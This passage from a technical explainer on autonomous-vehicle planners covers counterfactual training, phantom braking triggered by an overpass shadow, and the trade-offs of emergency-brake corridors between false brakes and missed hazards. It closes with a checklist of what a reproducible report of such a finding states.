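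In *VeriDrive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), a program generates a counterfactual path for the car and checks it against the annotated scene for collisions, running red lights and leaving the drivable area. A language model writes the training text, and the planner learns only from text that agrees with the program's results. VeriDrive's collision rate was 0.24%, compared with 0.30% for OmniDrive, which has the same underlying planner. Its rate of leaving the drivable area was 2.03%, compared with 3.00% for OmniDrive. Path error was about the same. Using two or four counterfactuals per scene instead of one gave slightly worse results. The researchers note that their checks do not establish that the planner's explanations are faithful.

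Both methods improved average scores, but neither study tested a specific false cue. Their counterfactuals change the car's action but not the scene, so a planner could learn from them that driving into a barrier is bad and still brake for shadows. To stop the planner from braking for the shadow in the overpass case, it would make more sense to train on pairs of scenes with and without the shadow, where the correct action is to hold speed in both. The test would then need different scenes and, ideally, a different editing tool, because the planner might learn to recognise the edits.

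### When the repair creates a new fault

A model can also swap one shortcut for another. Oh and Lee's models became more cautious after learning to write counterfactuals, even in normal driving. When three pairs of models were tested on clips without accidents, those trained with counterfactuals chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of the clips, compared with 12% to 25% for those trained without them. In a separate test on OmniDrive's data, counterfactual training reduced the share of paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways from 8.85% to 3.07%. Most recorded paths are nearly straight, so driving straighter can improve the average score even if the model understands the scene no better.

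A repair for phantom braking can also make the car miss real hazards. Hiratsuka and colleagues added an emergency brake that reacts to obstacles in a corridor extending 1.3 metres from the planned path. It reduced the average number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11. They had narrowed the corridor to prevent false braking. In one set of runs, 6 of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side that entered the corridor too late or not at all. The brake also increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, from 15 to 25.

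*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency braking system with cautious settings in simulated crossing traffic. The system braked falsely in 1.12% of harmless cases and braked in 76% of avoidable collisions (26,276 of 34,663). Its designers accept the missed collisions because the system only backs up the main driving system. Without such a backup, even a short lapse can be serious. In the motorway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. A repair that makes software wait several frames before acting on a detection could cause a similar delay.

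The engineers in the overpass case therefore need a second set of scenes, with the same shadow and lorry but also a stationary car in the lane. Suppose that after retraining, false braking falls from 60 to 9 in 200 scenes, but correct braking for the stationary car also falls, from 197 to 181 in 200. The planner then misses 9.5% of stationary cars instead of 1.5%. If the car meets 1,000 harmless scenes for every one with a stationary car, the repair prevents 255 false brakings and adds 0.08 missed cars, which is about 3,200 false brakings prevented for each additional miss. Many engineers would still reject this repair, because a miss at 20 m/s could be fatal.

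Errors of the same type also differ in severity. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates them by the braking or steering they would require. In one scene, a false object called for braking at only 1.46 m/s² but scored highest among false objects because it persisted for 24 frames. Avoiding a missed vehicle ahead would have required either braking at 10 m/s² or a gentle lane change.

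### What a report of the finding should state

Another team can repeat the work only if the report states:

- the software version, the model weights, the hardware and the random seeds
- the original recording, the frames used and the output that counted as braking
- the suspected trigger, as worded before the test
- where the fresh scenes came from, how many separate places they cover, and which ones the analysts excluded and why
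- the editing tool, the masks, the checks on the edited images and the control edits
- all four counts of the paired comparison, with the size of the effect and its uncertainty
- what the repair changed, and its effect on both false braking and missed hazards, measured on scenes that played no part in the repair

As the OCTET user study suggests, at least two people should describe the trigger independently.

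Hiratsuka and colleagues provide much of this. They give the exact version of their code, the training settings, the random seed and every pairwise comparison, and they inspected the remaining collisions by hand. They disclose that they tuned the emergency brake on the same 150 scenes they used to evaluate it, so its benefit may be smaller on other scenes. Peng and colleagues describe their method in detail, but they trained and tested their model on 80,000 hours of proprietary recordings, so outsiders can try the method only on other data.
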